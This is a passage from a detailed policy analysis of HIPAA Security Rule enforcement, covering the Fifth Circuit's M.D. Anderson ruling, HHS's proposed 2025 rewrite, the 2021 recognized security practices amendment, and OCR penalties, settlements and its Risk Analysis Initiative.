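|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 2011 | $566,000 | $566,000 | $100,000 |
| Encryption, 2012 | $732,000 | $732,000 | $100,000 |
| Encryption, 2013 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Disclosure, 2012 | $31,285,000 | $1,500,000 | $100,000 |
| Disclosure, 2013 | $3,598,000 | $1,500,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $36,231,000 | $4,348,000 | $450,000 |

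Under the lower cap, a fine of $2,000 a day stops growing after 50 days, so the cap weakens the penalty most for long neglect like M.D. Anderson's.

Oldham also objected to how HHS had handled harm. Its regulations required it to consider whether a violation had caused physical, financial or reputational harm, or had kept anyone from getting care, and it could prove none of these. The administrative law judge had excused this because the penalty was a small fraction of the maximum, but he had used the wrong maximum.

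### The arguments for and against the ruling

The best argument for the ruling is that hospitals lacked notice of how much encryption the specification required. A hospital reading it in 2011 could not have learned whether it had to encrypt 90 percent of its devices, 99 percent, or all of them, and HHS supplied no number in court either. If the standard becomes clear only after a breach, then every breach proves a violation. The HHS judge held the hospital to the method it had selected, which made its own policy the legal standard. Under that approach, a hospital with an ambitious policy faces more liability than one that promises little. An agency has a fairly weak claim to enforce an unwritten rule when it can write a clearer one and take comments from the people who will have to pay for it.

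The best argument against the ruling is that the court had a third option besides accepting any encryption mechanism at all and requiring a perfect one. Francis (2021) points out in *The False Dilemmas of the Fifth Circuit's HIPAA Ruling* that HHS punished M.D. Anderson for not taking further steps after the hospital decided that its own circumstances called for them, not for being imperfect. Encryption is an addressable specification, so the court could have asked whether the hospital's safeguard was reasonable and appropriate in its setting. Oldham set that question aside in a footnote because both sides agreed that the hospital had considered encryption appropriate and had tried to adopt it.

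The text of the Security Rule also supports HHS more than the opinion suggests. The encryption specification is part of a broader access control standard, which requires technical policies and procedures that allow access only to people and programs with access rights. The general rules require an organization to ensure the confidentiality of *all* the electronic patient data it holds. HHS's judge relied on both provisions, but Oldham interpreted the specification without discussing either.

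The facts also differ from one device to the next. The visiting researcher lost her drive more than a year after the hospital had bought IronKeys, which fits reasonably well with Oldham's account of an employee who ignored a working system. But when a thief took the laptop, the hospital had not begun the mass encryption it had announced four years earlier, so the physician had no laptop program to ignore. The intern lost her drive before the hospital had bought the IronKeys that Oldham counted as part of its mechanism. He did not mention the 2009 hold or the date of the purchase, and he treated the hospital's internal warnings as a wish "to do more in the future".

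Francis has the better argument about the laptop, because under a reasonableness test HHS could have penalized four years of delay without also penalizing the organization with a million drives. But HHS contributed a lot to the ruling against it. Its judge read the rule as requiring organizations to make every system inaccessible to unauthorized users, which is close to the absolute standard that Oldham mocked. HHS's adjudicators also declined to consider the statutory arguments, and its lawyers never argued that the regulations were ambiguous, so the court had no agency interpretation to defer to.

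### "Implement" and "deploy"

HHS took up Oldham's invitation to write a different rule. Its *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), published on January 6, 2025, proposes revising nearly the whole Security Rule. It includes court decisions among the reasons for the change and discusses M.D. Anderson, quoting the passage on how effective a mechanism must be. HHS worried that organizations would conclude that they need only write policies about technical matters, and need not apply working technology to all their patient data.

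The current Security Rule uses the word "implement" throughout without defining it. Under the proposal, an organization has implemented a safeguard only if the safeguard functions as expected and is in effect throughout the enterprise, not just on some laptops or servers.

"Deploy" is a narrower term that applies to technology. A technical safeguard is deployed only when it is configured, in use, and operational throughout the organization. HHS adds that policies and procedures are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a policy against malicious software counts as implemented only once anti-malware protection is running on every relevant system. The current wording on automatic logoff calls for electronic procedures that end an idle session, while the new wording would require the organization to deploy technical controls that do so.

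HHS also proposed defining "technical controls" as mechanisms in hardware, software or firmware that the system itself carries out. It did so because it believed the court had taken "technical policies and procedures" to mean written policies on technical subjects. Oldham never interpreted that phrase directly, but he did accept that a hospital could create a mechanism partly by having employees sign an agreement. The new definition would rule that out for a technical safeguard.

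These definitions would easily settle the case of the M.D. Anderson laptop, since a hospital that has not begun encrypting its laptops has neither implemented nor deployed laptop encryption. The organization with a million drives is a harder case. If "throughout" means every device, three missed drives would again put it in violation, this time under a rule that HHS has properly proposed and opened to comment. The proposal has limited exceptions to encryption, and the lowest penalty tier covers an organization that could not have known of the gap, but the organization would still be in violation. HHS could have avoided this by defining an acceptable error rate, or by asking whether an organization finds and fixes exceptions quickly. Instead it chose a clear standard that probably no large hospital could meet every day of the year.

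The definitions also require a safeguard to work everywhere in the organization, but they don't name a period over which it must have worked, as a test of operating effectiveness would. Other parts of the proposal would partly fill this gap. An organization would have to keep an inventory of its technology and a map of how patient data moves through its systems. An investigator could then compare a list of devices with the list of encrypted ones, which OCR's desk auditors could never do because they had no such list. Some duties would also have deadlines. An organization would have to cut off a departing employee's access within one hour and, if the employee also had access to another organization's systems, tell that organization within 24 hours. Logs can show whether each deadline was met.

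### Yearly audits, tests and vendor verification

The current rule requires organizations only to review and modify their security measures "as needed". HHS wanted them to test the measures too. It had found that many organizations document their measures so poorly that they don't know which ones they have put in place. The proposal would therefore set a schedule for the checks.

| Check | How often | What the organization would have to do |
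|---|---|---|
| Tests of security measures | At least every 12 months | Test whether specified measures work, and change them where needed |
| Vulnerability scans | At least every 6 months | Run automated searches for known weaknesses |
| Penetration tests | At least every 12 months | Have qualified people try to break in |
| Compliance audit | At least every 12 months | Check and document compliance with each requirement of the Security Rule |
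| Business associate verification | At least every 12 months | Obtain written proof that each vendor has deployed the required technical safeguards |

The scans and penetration tests would produce the strongest evidence because they examine the systems themselves. A scan can find a forgotten server that a desk auditor would miss. But a penetration test covers only the days the testers worked and the parts of the network they had permission to attack.

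The compliance audit is weaker than its name suggests, because an organization could carry it out with its own staff and would keep the results instead of filing them with OCR. The poor risk analyses that OCR saw in 2016 and 2017 give little reason to expect organizations to audit themselves rigorously. The yearly audit might still provide an investigator with dated evidence of what the organization knew, but that also gives organizations a reason not to look very hard for problems.

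The proposal's vendor verification requirement would close a larger gap. Today a covered entity needs a contract in which the business associate promises to protect the data, but the Security Rule doesn't require the covered entity to check that it does. Under the proposal, the covered entity would have to obtain written verification every year. A person with suitable cybersecurity knowledge would analyze the vendor's systems in writing, and someone with authority at the vendor would certify that the analysis was accurate. Vendors would have to obtain the same verification from their subcontractors. Because the analyst could be one of the vendor's own employees, the covered entity would get a better-supported attestation but no guarantee of an independent test.

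### Cost, opposition and delay

HHS estimated that the rewrite would cost about $9 billion in its first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four, or roughly $33 billion over five years. It calculated that the new requirements would pay for themselves if they reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16 percent, but it did not forecast how many breaches they would prevent. After two decades of enforcement, OCR had little evidence for predicting that the rule would achieve that reduction.

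In December 2025, a coalition of hospital systems and provider associations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. The coalition was led by the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospitals' technology chiefs, and objected mainly to the expense and the short time to comply. Hospitals would have to pay for the changes themselves, and small and rural ones have the least money and the fewest security staff.

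The objection about time is serious. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and organizations would then have 180 days to comply, about eight months in total. M.D. Anderson, which is far richer than a rural hospital, announced its encryption project in 2008 and still had more than 2,600 unencrypted computers in January 2014. HHS argued in advance that the standard period was enough because most of the proposed requirements only spelled out what the Security Rule already demanded. It also argued that most software now has encryption built in, which was much less true in 2008. That is a good answer for laptops, but it is less convincing for network maps, yearly audits and vendor verification, which many organizations would have to start from nothing. A first-year cost of $9 billion is also hard to reconcile with the claim that most obligations would not change substantially.

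The cost objection is harder to judge. If organizations had complied with the existing rule, they would already have spent some of the $9 billion, and it would be odd to count that overdue spending against a rule that makes the work explicit. But the Fifth Circuit held that the existing rule doesn't require what HHS thought it did, at least for encryption, so some of the duties would be new for hospitals in its three states.

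HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposed rewrite, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, and had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026. It missed that date, and the government's regulatory agenda now lists the rewrite as a "long-term action", with final action projected for July 2027, as McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reported. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) cautions that such dates are nonbinding planning estimates.

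Earlier HIPAA rules give some idea of the Security Rule proposal's chances. HHS proposed one set of changes in July 2010 and finalized them in January 2013, under a single president (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The Security Rule proposal came from the Biden administration, and its fate now depends on the Trump administration. Proposals can survive a change of president, however. The first Trump administration drafted changes to the Privacy Rule that lay dormant throughout Biden's term and began moving again in 2026.

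HHS had neither finalized nor withdrawn the Security Rule proposal by the end of July 2026. If it publishes a final rule in July 2027, organizations would have to comply from about March 2028 under the proposed timetable, seven years after the ruling. Until then the existing rule applies, including its specification for "a mechanism".

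## The 2021 amendment on recognized security practices

The Fifth Circuit's ruling made it hard for OCR to punish organizations whose controls exist but don't operate. A law that had taken effect earlier that month offers organizations a lighter penalty if they can prove that their controls were in use.

The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 116–321* (2021) amended the HITECH Act so that HHS must consider an organization's security program when it sets a fine, shortens an audit or agrees on a settlement. To benefit, the organization must show that it had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. The American Hospital Association had pushed for the amendment. In its *HHS releases video documenting recognized HIPAA security practices* (2022), its cybersecurity adviser, John Riggi, called the change "regulatory relief" for organizations hit by a cyberattack.

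### What Congress offered

A security practice counts as recognized if it comes from one of three sources:

- standards and guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, develops under section 2(c)(15) of the NIST Act, which in practice means its Cybersecurity Framework;
- approaches issued under section 405(d) of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, such as the Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices, which are specific to health care;
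- other cybersecurity programs that regulations under some other statute develop or recognize.

The organization chooses which practices to follow, as long as its choice is consistent with the Security Rule. Ferguson (2022), in *Office of Civil Rights Guidance on Recognized Security Practices*, reported that OCR knew of no program that qualified under the "other" category, which covers programs beyond the two that Congress named. OCR wants a legal citation for any such program, and the law firm BakerHostetler's *OCR releases YouTube Addressing “Recognized Security Practices” in HIPAA Enforcement Context* pointed out that this could exclude popular private frameworks such as the CIS Critical Security Controls.

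Adequate proof of recognized security practices may reduce a fine, end an audit early and favorably, or soften the terms of a Security Rule settlement. HHS "shall consider" the evidence, but the practices "may" have these effects and need not, so OCR could consider a flawless submission and still impose the full fine. Congress also specified that the amendment does not limit HHS's power to enforce the Security Rule. A hospital that follows the NIST framework but never completes a proper risk analysis still violates the rule, and OCR can fine it.

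Choosing not to adopt recognized security practices creates no liability, and HHS may not use the amendment to raise a fine or increase the length or number of audits because an organization lacks them. An organization without evidence of these practices loses only the chance of a reduced penalty. Submitting evidence carries some risk, however, because nothing in the amendment stops OCR from using the documents to find further violations.

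### What OCR accepts as proof

Congress did not define "in place". In a request for public comment, *Considerations for Implementing the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health* (2022), the HHS Office for Civil Rights equated the phrase with "implement" in the Security Rule and cited a 2003 statement that implemented procedures "must be in use". An organization would therefore have to show that its practices were fully implemented, meaning "actively and consistently in use" over the relevant period. This is close to an auditor's definition of operating effectiveness.

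The Fifth Circuit had declined to apply this meaning of "implement" to M.D. Anderson's encryption. OCR can insist on it more easily here because, although OCR must prove a violation to impose a penalty, an organization seeking a reduced penalty must prove that its practices operated. If its records are patchy, it pays what it would have paid anyway.

OCR was less sure what good proof would look like. It asked commenters how they made sure practices were in use on servers, mobile devices and medical devices, and continuously over 12 months. On October 31, 2022, it released a video in which its cybersecurity adviser, Nick Heesters, answered some of the questions it had received. He said it would not be enough to show initial adoption, future plans or use on only some systems, or to send only a chart matching the organization's policies to the NIST framework.

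Heesters listed examples of acceptable evidence, most of them documents. Ferguson and The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Explains HITECH Recognized Security Practices* both recorded the list. An organization does not have to send every item and may send others.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Policies and procedures | What staff should do |
| Project plans and meeting minutes | That people planned the work; minutes from throughout the year could show that they kept at it |
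| Diagrams and written descriptions | How a control should work, and which systems it should cover |
| Training materials | What the organization meant to teach, but not who attended |
| Vendor contracts | That a vendor promised a service |
| Documents with implementation dates | When use began, but not whether it continued |
| Screenshots | That a setting was on at one moment, on one system |
| System reports | Operation, if they cover the whole period and every system |
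| Sample results of vulnerability scans | Operation on the days of the scans, for the systems scanned |

Only system reports and scan results are direct evidence that a control operated. For laptop encryption, the strongest submission would be dated monthly reports listing every laptop and its encryption status. Heesters also stressed the inventory of hardware and software, which matters because a report that 400 laptops are encrypted means little unless OCR knows how many laptops the organization has.

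OCR keeps its request open, so an organization can add evidence as its program changes. But the organization chooses what to send, including which scan results serve as the sample. A Type 2 report would be stronger on this point because an independent accountant chooses the items to test. OCR set a demanding standard in 2022, but it still decides whether an organization meets that standard by reading documents, as it did in the desk audits.

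### Warby Parker

Warby Parker, an eyewear company that sells online and in about 200 stores, is a covered entity because it provides health care and sends health information electronically. On November 26, 2018, it noticed unusual login attempts on its website. Attackers were using credential stuffing, trying usernames and passwords stolen from other sites in the hope that customers had reused them. The attacks ran from September 25 to November 30 and exposed data on 197,986 people, including the eyewear prescriptions of 177,890. Four more attacks between 2019 and 2022 reached another 484 accounts.

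These details come from the *Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024) that the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) sent to the company on September 5, 2024. OCR had begun investigating five years earlier and charged the company with three violations of the Security Rule, all in the "reasonable cause" tier. It calculated the penalties at $1,424 a day, up to $100,000 a year for each violation.

| Violation | When it ended | Before the yearly cap | After the cap |
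|---|---|---|---|
| No accurate and thorough risk analysis | Still open in September 2024 | $3,119,984 | $700,000 |
| Inadequate risk management | July 29, 2022 | $1,987,904 | $500,000 |
| No regular review of system activity, such as access logs | May 12, 2020 | $837,312 | $300,000 |
| Total | | $5,945,200 | $1,500,000 |

On January 12, 2024, OCR gave Warby Parker the chance to show that it had recognized security practices, and the company responded on February 5. OCR examined what it called "all the data, policies and procedures" and concluded that the response did not adequately demonstrate that the company had "substantially implemented" these practices in the previous 12 months. OCR left the penalty at $1.5 million.

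OCR did not identify the program that Warby Parker said it followed, describe the documents, or explain whether they failed on dates, coverage or content. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company had a working program with poor records or no real program. The documents probably failed in part because the company had still not done an adequate risk analysis, which is a basic part of the NIST framework. But by early 2024 the other two violations had ended well over 12 months earlier, so Warby Parker may have had some good evidence to offer.

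No judge reviewed the rejection, because the company's lawyer told the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) on December 10, 2024 that the company would not contest the penalty. The next day, OCR's *Notice of Final Determination* (2024) made the full amount due.

### The penalties that OCR reduced

HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of settlements and penalties updated to August 2025, includes four civil money penalties for security failures since the amendment passed. OCR considered recognized security practices in all four and lowered two of the penalties.

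Providence Medical Institute, a group of medical offices in Southern California, received the larger percentage reduction. In 2016 it bought an orthopedic practice that kept its own computer network. Ransomware attackers encrypted the practice's records on three consecutive Sundays in February and March 2018, affecting 85,000 people. Staff had been sharing administrator logins, and Providence did not change the stolen ones between attacks. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Providence Medical Institute Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024) sets a $300,000 penalty, then reduces it by 20 percent because Providence showed that it followed the section 405(d) practices.

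The other reduction went to Gulf Coast Pain Consultants. A contractor who had stopped working for the practice in August 2018 could still log in to its records system, and opened the records of about 34,310 people over the next six months. HHS cut the practice's penalty by 15 percent, from $1.4 million to $1.19 million, for following NIST practices.

Children's Hospital Colorado received no reduction on its $548,265 penalty, which followed two breaches of staff email accounts. The hospital sent evidence in July and August 2021, which OCR found inadequate. According to HHS, when OCR asked again in May 2022, the hospital referred it to the earlier submission without adding anything.

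| Organization | Breach | When it sent evidence | First adequate risk analysis | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providence | February–March 2018 | October 2021 | Not charged | 20% |
| Children's Hospital Colorado | July 2017 and April 2020 | July–August 2021 | February 2021 | None |
| Gulf Coast | September 2018–February 2019 | July 2024 | September 2022 | 15% |
| Warby Parker | September–November 2018 | February 2024 | None by September 2024 | None |

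The two organizations that OCR turned down each had less than a full year of adequate risk analysis when they sent their evidence, while Gulf Coast had nearly two years. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that OCR treats the risk analysis as essential. Children's Hospital probably came close to qualifying, since its risk analysis was 15 months old by May 2022 and new documents sent then might have succeeded. A reduction of 15 to 20 percent on the $348,265 Security Rule part of its penalty would have saved it roughly $52,000 to $70,000.

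Congress did not specify which event the 12 months are counted back from, as OCR acknowledged in 2022. OCR has not applied the amendment as some commentators expected. The HIPAA Journal understood the period to be the year before the security incident, and BakerHostetler expected safeguards adopted in response to a breach to earn no credit. Before its breach, Gulf Coast had no adequate risk analysis and no proper procedure for ending the access of people who left. It fixed the procedure in April 2020 and the risk analysis in 2022, and OCR asked in July 2024 about "the previous 12 months". Gulf Coast almost certainly earned its discount for its security in 2023 and 2024, about five years after the contractor last logged in.

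In Providence's case too, the evidence from 2021 probably described different systems from the ones the attackers had entered, because the orthopedic practice had moved onto Providence's own network in May 2019.

This reading gives an organization under investigation a reason to build a security program and keep it running, which OCR's audits did not. The wording also supports it, since Congress tied the 12 months to HHS's determination. But under this reading, the discount is no evidence that any control worked at the time of the breach. An organization can neglect security, suffer a breach, catch up during the long investigation and still qualify. Counting back from the breach would better reward organizations that had prepared, though it would not encourage repairs afterward.

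OCR also softened its wording, from "fully implemented" in its 2022 guidance to "substantially" implemented or "sufficient" implementation in its penalty notices. Some leniency is sensible, because requiring perfection would disqualify every large hospital. But OCR has not explained how much implementation is enough, or why it reduced Providence's penalty by 20 percent and Gulf Coast's by 15, so other organizations can learn little from the notices about how to qualify for a reduction.

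Any effect on settlements is harder to detect. OCR publishes the amount an organization agrees to pay but normally not how the two sides arrived at it, so a discount could go unnoticed. The HIPAA cases that HHS announced from December 2025 to July 2026 were all settlements. The benefit for audits had no effect for years because OCR was not conducting any.

### Whether organizations changed their practices

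Representative Frank Pallone told the House in 2020 that the bill would encourage organizations to do "everything in their power to safeguard patient data". No published survey appears to measure whether it did. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Groups Provide Feedback on HITECH Recognized Security Practices* reported that health care groups responded to OCR's 2022 request, but comments from trade associations can't show how many hospitals adopted a program because of the law.

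Lawyers' advice to clients offers some indirect evidence of the amendment's effect. BakerHostetler wrote that many of OCR's data requests began to include a section on recognized practices soon after the amendment passed, and that clients should not treat the practices as optional. Ferguson observed that many organizations already used the NIST framework or the section 405(d) practices but might lack documents to prove it across the whole enterprise. She advised them to update their inventories and record what they had. If she was right, the amendment's main effect may have been better records of existing programs, which would still be useful given the poor records that OCR's desk auditors found.

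The financial incentive was small. The HHS Office for Civil Rights put 2024's payments in complaint cases at $1,180,781, which leaves about $8.8 million for the 13 compliance reviews that ended in a payment, or $674,000 each. A 20 percent discount, the same as Providence received, would save such an organization about $135,000. But only one review in 61 ended in a payment, so the discount was worth about $2,200 on average to an organization that already knew it faced a review, and most organizations don't face one in a given year. That sum is too small to justify building a security program, and it might not even cover the cost of collecting the evidence.

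A hospital might still value the discount if its lawyers worry more about a rare, very large penalty than about the average one. Softer settlement terms could also spare it a year or more of monitoring, which may cost more than the payment. Organizations that adopt the NIST framework presumably do so mainly to prevent attacks and see the discount as a small bonus.

### A reward for proof or a penalty for failure

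Rewarding organizations that prove their security practices has advantages over punishing failure. The organization holds the logs, inventories and scan results, and OCR has few investigators to look for them. A discount on penalties gives organizations a reason to keep records, which penalties alone can discourage. The discount also avoids most of the fairness problem that troubled the Fifth Circuit, because an organization that misjudges a vague standard loses a benefit instead of incurring a fine.

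But the discount is worth less when the penalty it reduces is smaller. In Gulf Coast's case, the yearly cap cut about $2.9 million from the total calculated at OCR's daily rate, and Gulf Coast did not have to prove anything to get that reduction. Its evidence of a year of good security removed another $210,000. By lowering the caps in 2019, OCR also reduced the value of the discount that Congress created two years later. In all four cases, OCR treated every other factor it must weigh, including harm and past compliance, as neutral, so recognized security practices were the only factor that changed the final amount.

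The amendment also gives organizations credit too late. OCR usually looks at their evidence after a breach or complaint has started an investigation, so a hospital whose controls prevent breaches all year gets no credit and no review. The audit benefit could have changed this if OCR had audited regularly. Organizations with good evidence could have earned shorter audits before anything went wrong, and OCR would have learned about controls that worked, not only those that failed.

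The organizations with the worst security have the least reason to respond, because they have nothing to submit and Congress barred OCR from holding that against them. Penalties for failure do reach some of them, but usually after patients' data has been breached. The proposed rewrite of the Security Rule would require every organization it covers to have working controls. Unless HHS finalizes it, an organization that can't show its controls operated is no worse off under the amendment than one that never tried.

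## Settlements, corrective action plans and the Risk Analysis Initiative

OCR penalized Warby Parker without requiring a corrective action plan, although it had found that the company still lacked an adequate risk analysis. Most organizations that pay OCR settle instead, and a settlement usually requires them to fix their security program under OCR's supervision for two or three years. Since late 2024, OCR has also pursued settlements specifically over the risk analysis requirement, through its Risk Analysis Initiative.

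### What each side gives up

OSF Healthcare System, which runs 16 hospitals in Illinois and Michigan, discovered ransomware on its network on April 23, 2021. In August it determined that the attackers had stolen data on 53,907 patients. OSF signed a settlement with HHS on July 1, 2026, in which OCR alleged four violations: OSF had no accurate and thorough risk analysis, unlawfully disclosed the patients' data, notified the patients late, and notified HHS late.

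OSF agreed to pay $552,250 and follow a corrective action plan for two years. In exchange, HHS agreed not to take further action over the four allegations as long as OSF keeps to the agreement. OSF did not admit liability, and HHS did not concede that OSF had complied with the law.

OSF also waived its right to a hearing and an appeal over the payment, so no judge examined the allegations. This matters most for the disclosure charge, because OCR treated the theft of the data as a disclosure by OSF, a reading that the Fifth Circuit rejected in M.D. Anderson. That ruling doesn't bind courts in Illinois, but it would have given OSF a good argument. OCR also used the charge in other 2026 settlements, so it still benefits somewhat from a legal theory that it lost in court.

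OCR can impose a fine but not a corrective action plan, so it has to negotiate for one. The OSF plan states that OSF accepts it as part of what it gives in return for HHS's release.

OCR's bargaining position therefore depends on the penalty it could impose if an organization refuses to settle. Consociate, a company that administers employee health plans, settled a single charge of inadequate risk analysis for $225,000 and two years of monitoring. The same charge made up $700,000 of Warby Parker's penalty. The difference between settlement and penalty amounts gives organizations a reason to accept a corrective action plan, but a lower cap on penalties reduces it. If the cap is low enough, some organizations will find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to do the work a plan requires.

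HHS can impose a penalty only within six years of a violation, but OSF's plan runs until July 2028, more than seven years after the attack. OSF therefore agreed that the period of the agreement, plus one more year, would not count toward that limit. Otherwise, OSF could have ignored the plan once the limit had passed on its 2021 violations.

### OSF's plan, clause by clause

| What OSF must do | Deadline | What OCR receives | Does it show a control in use? |
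|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a scope and method for a risk analysis | 60 days after signing | A document | No |
| Complete the risk analysis, with a full inventory of systems that handle electronic patient data | 90 days after OCR approves the method | A document, which OSF revises until OCR approves it | No, it describes controls |
| Write a risk management plan with a timeline for repairs | 90 days after OCR approves the risk analysis | A document, which OSF revises until OCR approves it | No |
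| Formally adopt the risk management plan | 60 days after OCR approves it | Nothing specified | No |
| Repeat the risk analysis once | During the two years | A document | Indirectly, if risks from the first analysis have gone |
| Investigate and report staff who break its policies | In each annual report | OSF's own account, or a signed statement that there were no cases | Only failures that OSF notices |
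| Train staff on HIPAA | In each annual report | A signed statement, with the number of staff still untrained | Only on OSF's word |
| Have an officer vouch for the annual report | Each year | A signed statement that the officer made a reasonable inquiry | No |
| Keep all records of compliance for six years | When OCR asks | Whatever OCR requests | Possibly |

The plan clearly improves on the desk audits in one respect, because OSF must keep revising its risk analysis until OCR accepts it, whereas OCR's auditors rated a bad analysis and moved on. Nearly everything else OSF must submit is a document or an attestation.

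The section on risk management is headed "Develop and Implement a Risk Management Plan", but its last deadline is for formal adoption. If OSF's analysis finds 300 unencrypted laptops, OSF must write down how and when it will encrypt them, and OCR must approve the schedule. The corrective action plan does not then require OSF to report how many it has encrypted. OCR could use the records clause to ask, and the second risk analysis might still list the laptops, but a busy investigator could easily reach the end of the two years without finding out.

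The clause on staff violations also covers only part of the problem. It applies when a member of staff breaks a policy, so it would probably cover an employee who copied records to a personal drive, but it might not cover a server that nobody had updated for a year.

The timetable also leaves OCR little time to supervise repairs. If OSF uses all the time it is allowed and OCR approves every document on the day it arrives, OSF will adopt its risk management plan 300 days after signing. That leaves about 14 months of monitoring, and any round of revisions would shorten it.

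Two other corrective action plans from 2026 require somewhat more. The employee health plan of Star Group, an energy company, agreed with HHS to document its review of network segmentation, vulnerability scanning, logging and alerts, and software updates. It must also begin carrying out its risk management plan within 30 days of approval and submit "evidence of policy implementation" to OCR. The agreement doesn't define that evidence, so system logs or a memo could qualify.

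Consociate must implement its risk management plan, not just adopt it, and report staff violations every quarter. HHS also required it to withhold patient data from any employee who hasn't signed a statement agreeing to follow its policies. An investigator could test that control by comparing two lists. But to show that the policies are in use, Consociate only has to send an owner's or officer's attestation that the policies "are being implemented".

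*Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, argues that OCR now treats risk analysis as an operational control and that the corrective action plans preview the proposed rewrite of the Security Rule. This is right about inventories, which both the plans and the proposal require. It is less convincing about testing, because the proposal sets a schedule for vulnerability scans and penetration tests and none of these three plans does.

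If OSF breaks its plan, OCR can send a notice that it intends to impose a penalty. OSF then has 30 days to show that it complies, has fixed the problem, or is working diligently on a fix with a reasonable timetable. If OCR isn't satisfied, it can pursue a penalty for the original violations and any new ones. But the agreement doesn't set an amount, and OCR would have to start the formal penalty process for events from 2021.

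Some states have made the threat more concrete. Smalley (2026), in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*, reported that four state attorneys general settled in November with the medical transcription, coding and imaging subsidiaries of Perry Johnson Companies. The firm's software had recorded the intruder's movements, but allegedly nobody had configured it to alert the security team, and the theft went on for two months. The firm will pay $300,000 now and another $9.7 million if it fails to make the required security reforms.

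A penalty whose amount is set in advance is a much better incentive than an unspecified one, provided the states check the reforms and the firm could pay. If it settled for $300,000 because it could afford no more, the $9.7 million may not deter it much.

### The Risk Analysis Initiative

OCR chose risk analysis for its campaign after years of finding weak risk analyses in audits and breach investigations. The initiative's first settlement, for $90,000, came on October 31, 2024, and HHS (2025) announced the eighth less than six months later, on April 25, 2025. The next six took almost 14 months. HHS (2026) announced the 11th on February 19, 2026, and the 14th followed on June 18, when the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts paid $450,000 over a ransomware attack in November 2021.

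The latest official count of Risk Analysis Initiative actions was still 14 in early November 2026, but it understates how often OCR alleges an inadequate risk analysis. In April 2026, HHS announced four ransomware settlements that all cited this failure, yet it put the initiative's total at 13, only two more than in February. The July announcement of the OSF settlement (HHS, 2026) also cited risk analysis and called the case OCR's 21st ransomware action, but gave no initiative number. OCR has not explained which cases it counts toward the initiative.

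The HIPAA Journal's *OSF Healthcare System Pays $552,250 to Settle OCR HIPAA Investigation* counted eight settlements from January to July 2026, totaling $2,280,250 and all involving a risk analysis failure. On October 29, Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania agreed to pay $800,000, bringing the year's total to at least nine settlements and $3,080,250.

| Organization | Breach reported | Settlement announced | Years between | Payment |
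|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Imaging | May 2020 | April 2026 | 5.9 | $375,000 |
| Regional Women's Health Group | December 2020 | April 2026 | 5.3 | $320,000 |
| OSF Healthcare | October 2021 | July 2026 | 4.8 | $552,250 |
| Star Group health plan | October 2021 | April 2026 | 4.5 | $245,000 |
| Consociate | November 2021 | April 2026 | 4.4 | $225,000 |
| Spencer Gifts health plans | January 2022 | June 2026 | 4.4 | $450,000 |
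| Lehigh Valley Health Network | May 2023 | October 2026 | 3.5 | $800,000 |

The four April settlements total $1,165,000, and the payments have little to do with how many people each breach affected. Spencer Gifts' plans paid about $45 per person, while Assured Imaging paid about $1.50. JD Supra's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach* describes the case of MMG, a vendor that held patients' contact details and appointment times. Data on about 15 million people ended up on the dark web, but MMG paid only $10,000, apparently because of its finances. It also accepted a three-year corrective action plan, a year longer than those for OSF, Star Group and Consociate.

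A small payment with a long corrective action plan is a reasonable settlement if OCR wants a firm that can't pay much to fix its problems. But it does little to deter other small vendors, which may conclude that the worst outcome is a modest bill and some paperwork.

OCR's overall pace of enforcement has slowed. HHS's list of settlements and penalties has 18 entries for January to July 2025, against eight settlements in the same months of 2026. Six of the 18 came in the first half of January 2025, just before a change of president, so the underlying decline is smaller than it looks. A shortage of investigators probably contributed to the decline. Settlements have not yet increased, although Sidley read HHS's creation of a separate division for health privacy, data and cybersecurity as a sign of more enforcement.

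The wait between breach and settlement, a median of 4.5 years in the table, is probably a bigger weakness. The risk analysis that OCR eventually approves for OSF will describe its systems in 2026 or 2027, which may have little in common with the ones the attackers entered in 2021. The staff responsible may have left, and the organization may have fixed the main problems years earlier. If it hasn't, patients' data has been at risk the whole time. The six-year limit on penalties may help explain why cases settle so late, since OCR's leverage shrinks as the limit approaches.

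### From finding risks to reducing them

A risk analysis protects nobody unless someone acts on it. On April 8, 2026, OCR released a video on that follow-up duty, risk management. According to Mintz's *OCR Video Emphasizes Ongoing Risk Management Under the HIPAA Security Rule*, a law firm's summary, OCR warned that policies and procedures alone are not sufficient evidence. It looks for documents showing that an organization actually put its security measures in place, such as:

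- plans for fixing risks, with time frames;
- meeting notes or internal messages that show progress;
- approvals by management;
- screenshots and configuration settings;
- audit logs and monitoring records.

The list closely resembles OCR's 2022 list for recognized security practices, and in both, only the logs and monitoring records can show that a control operated over a period. But organizations submit evidence of recognized practices to seek leniency, whereas risk management is required, so an organization that lacks evidence of it can be penalized.

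OCR also gave examples of failure. One organization required passwords of only four characters, which OCR said fell short of the "reasonable and appropriate" standard and contributed to a breach. Others knew about a weakness for years without fixing it, or let attackers exploit the same weakness repeatedly. Mintz notes that such cases often support a finding of willful neglect.

Enforcing only one of these duties would give organizations a bad incentive. If OCR penalized only those that found a risk and left it alone, organizations would be safer not looking for risks. If it penalized only missing risk analyses, an organization could avoid a penalty by writing a good analysis and fixing nothing. The initiative has so far had a problem close to the second one, and the new emphasis is a sensible correction.

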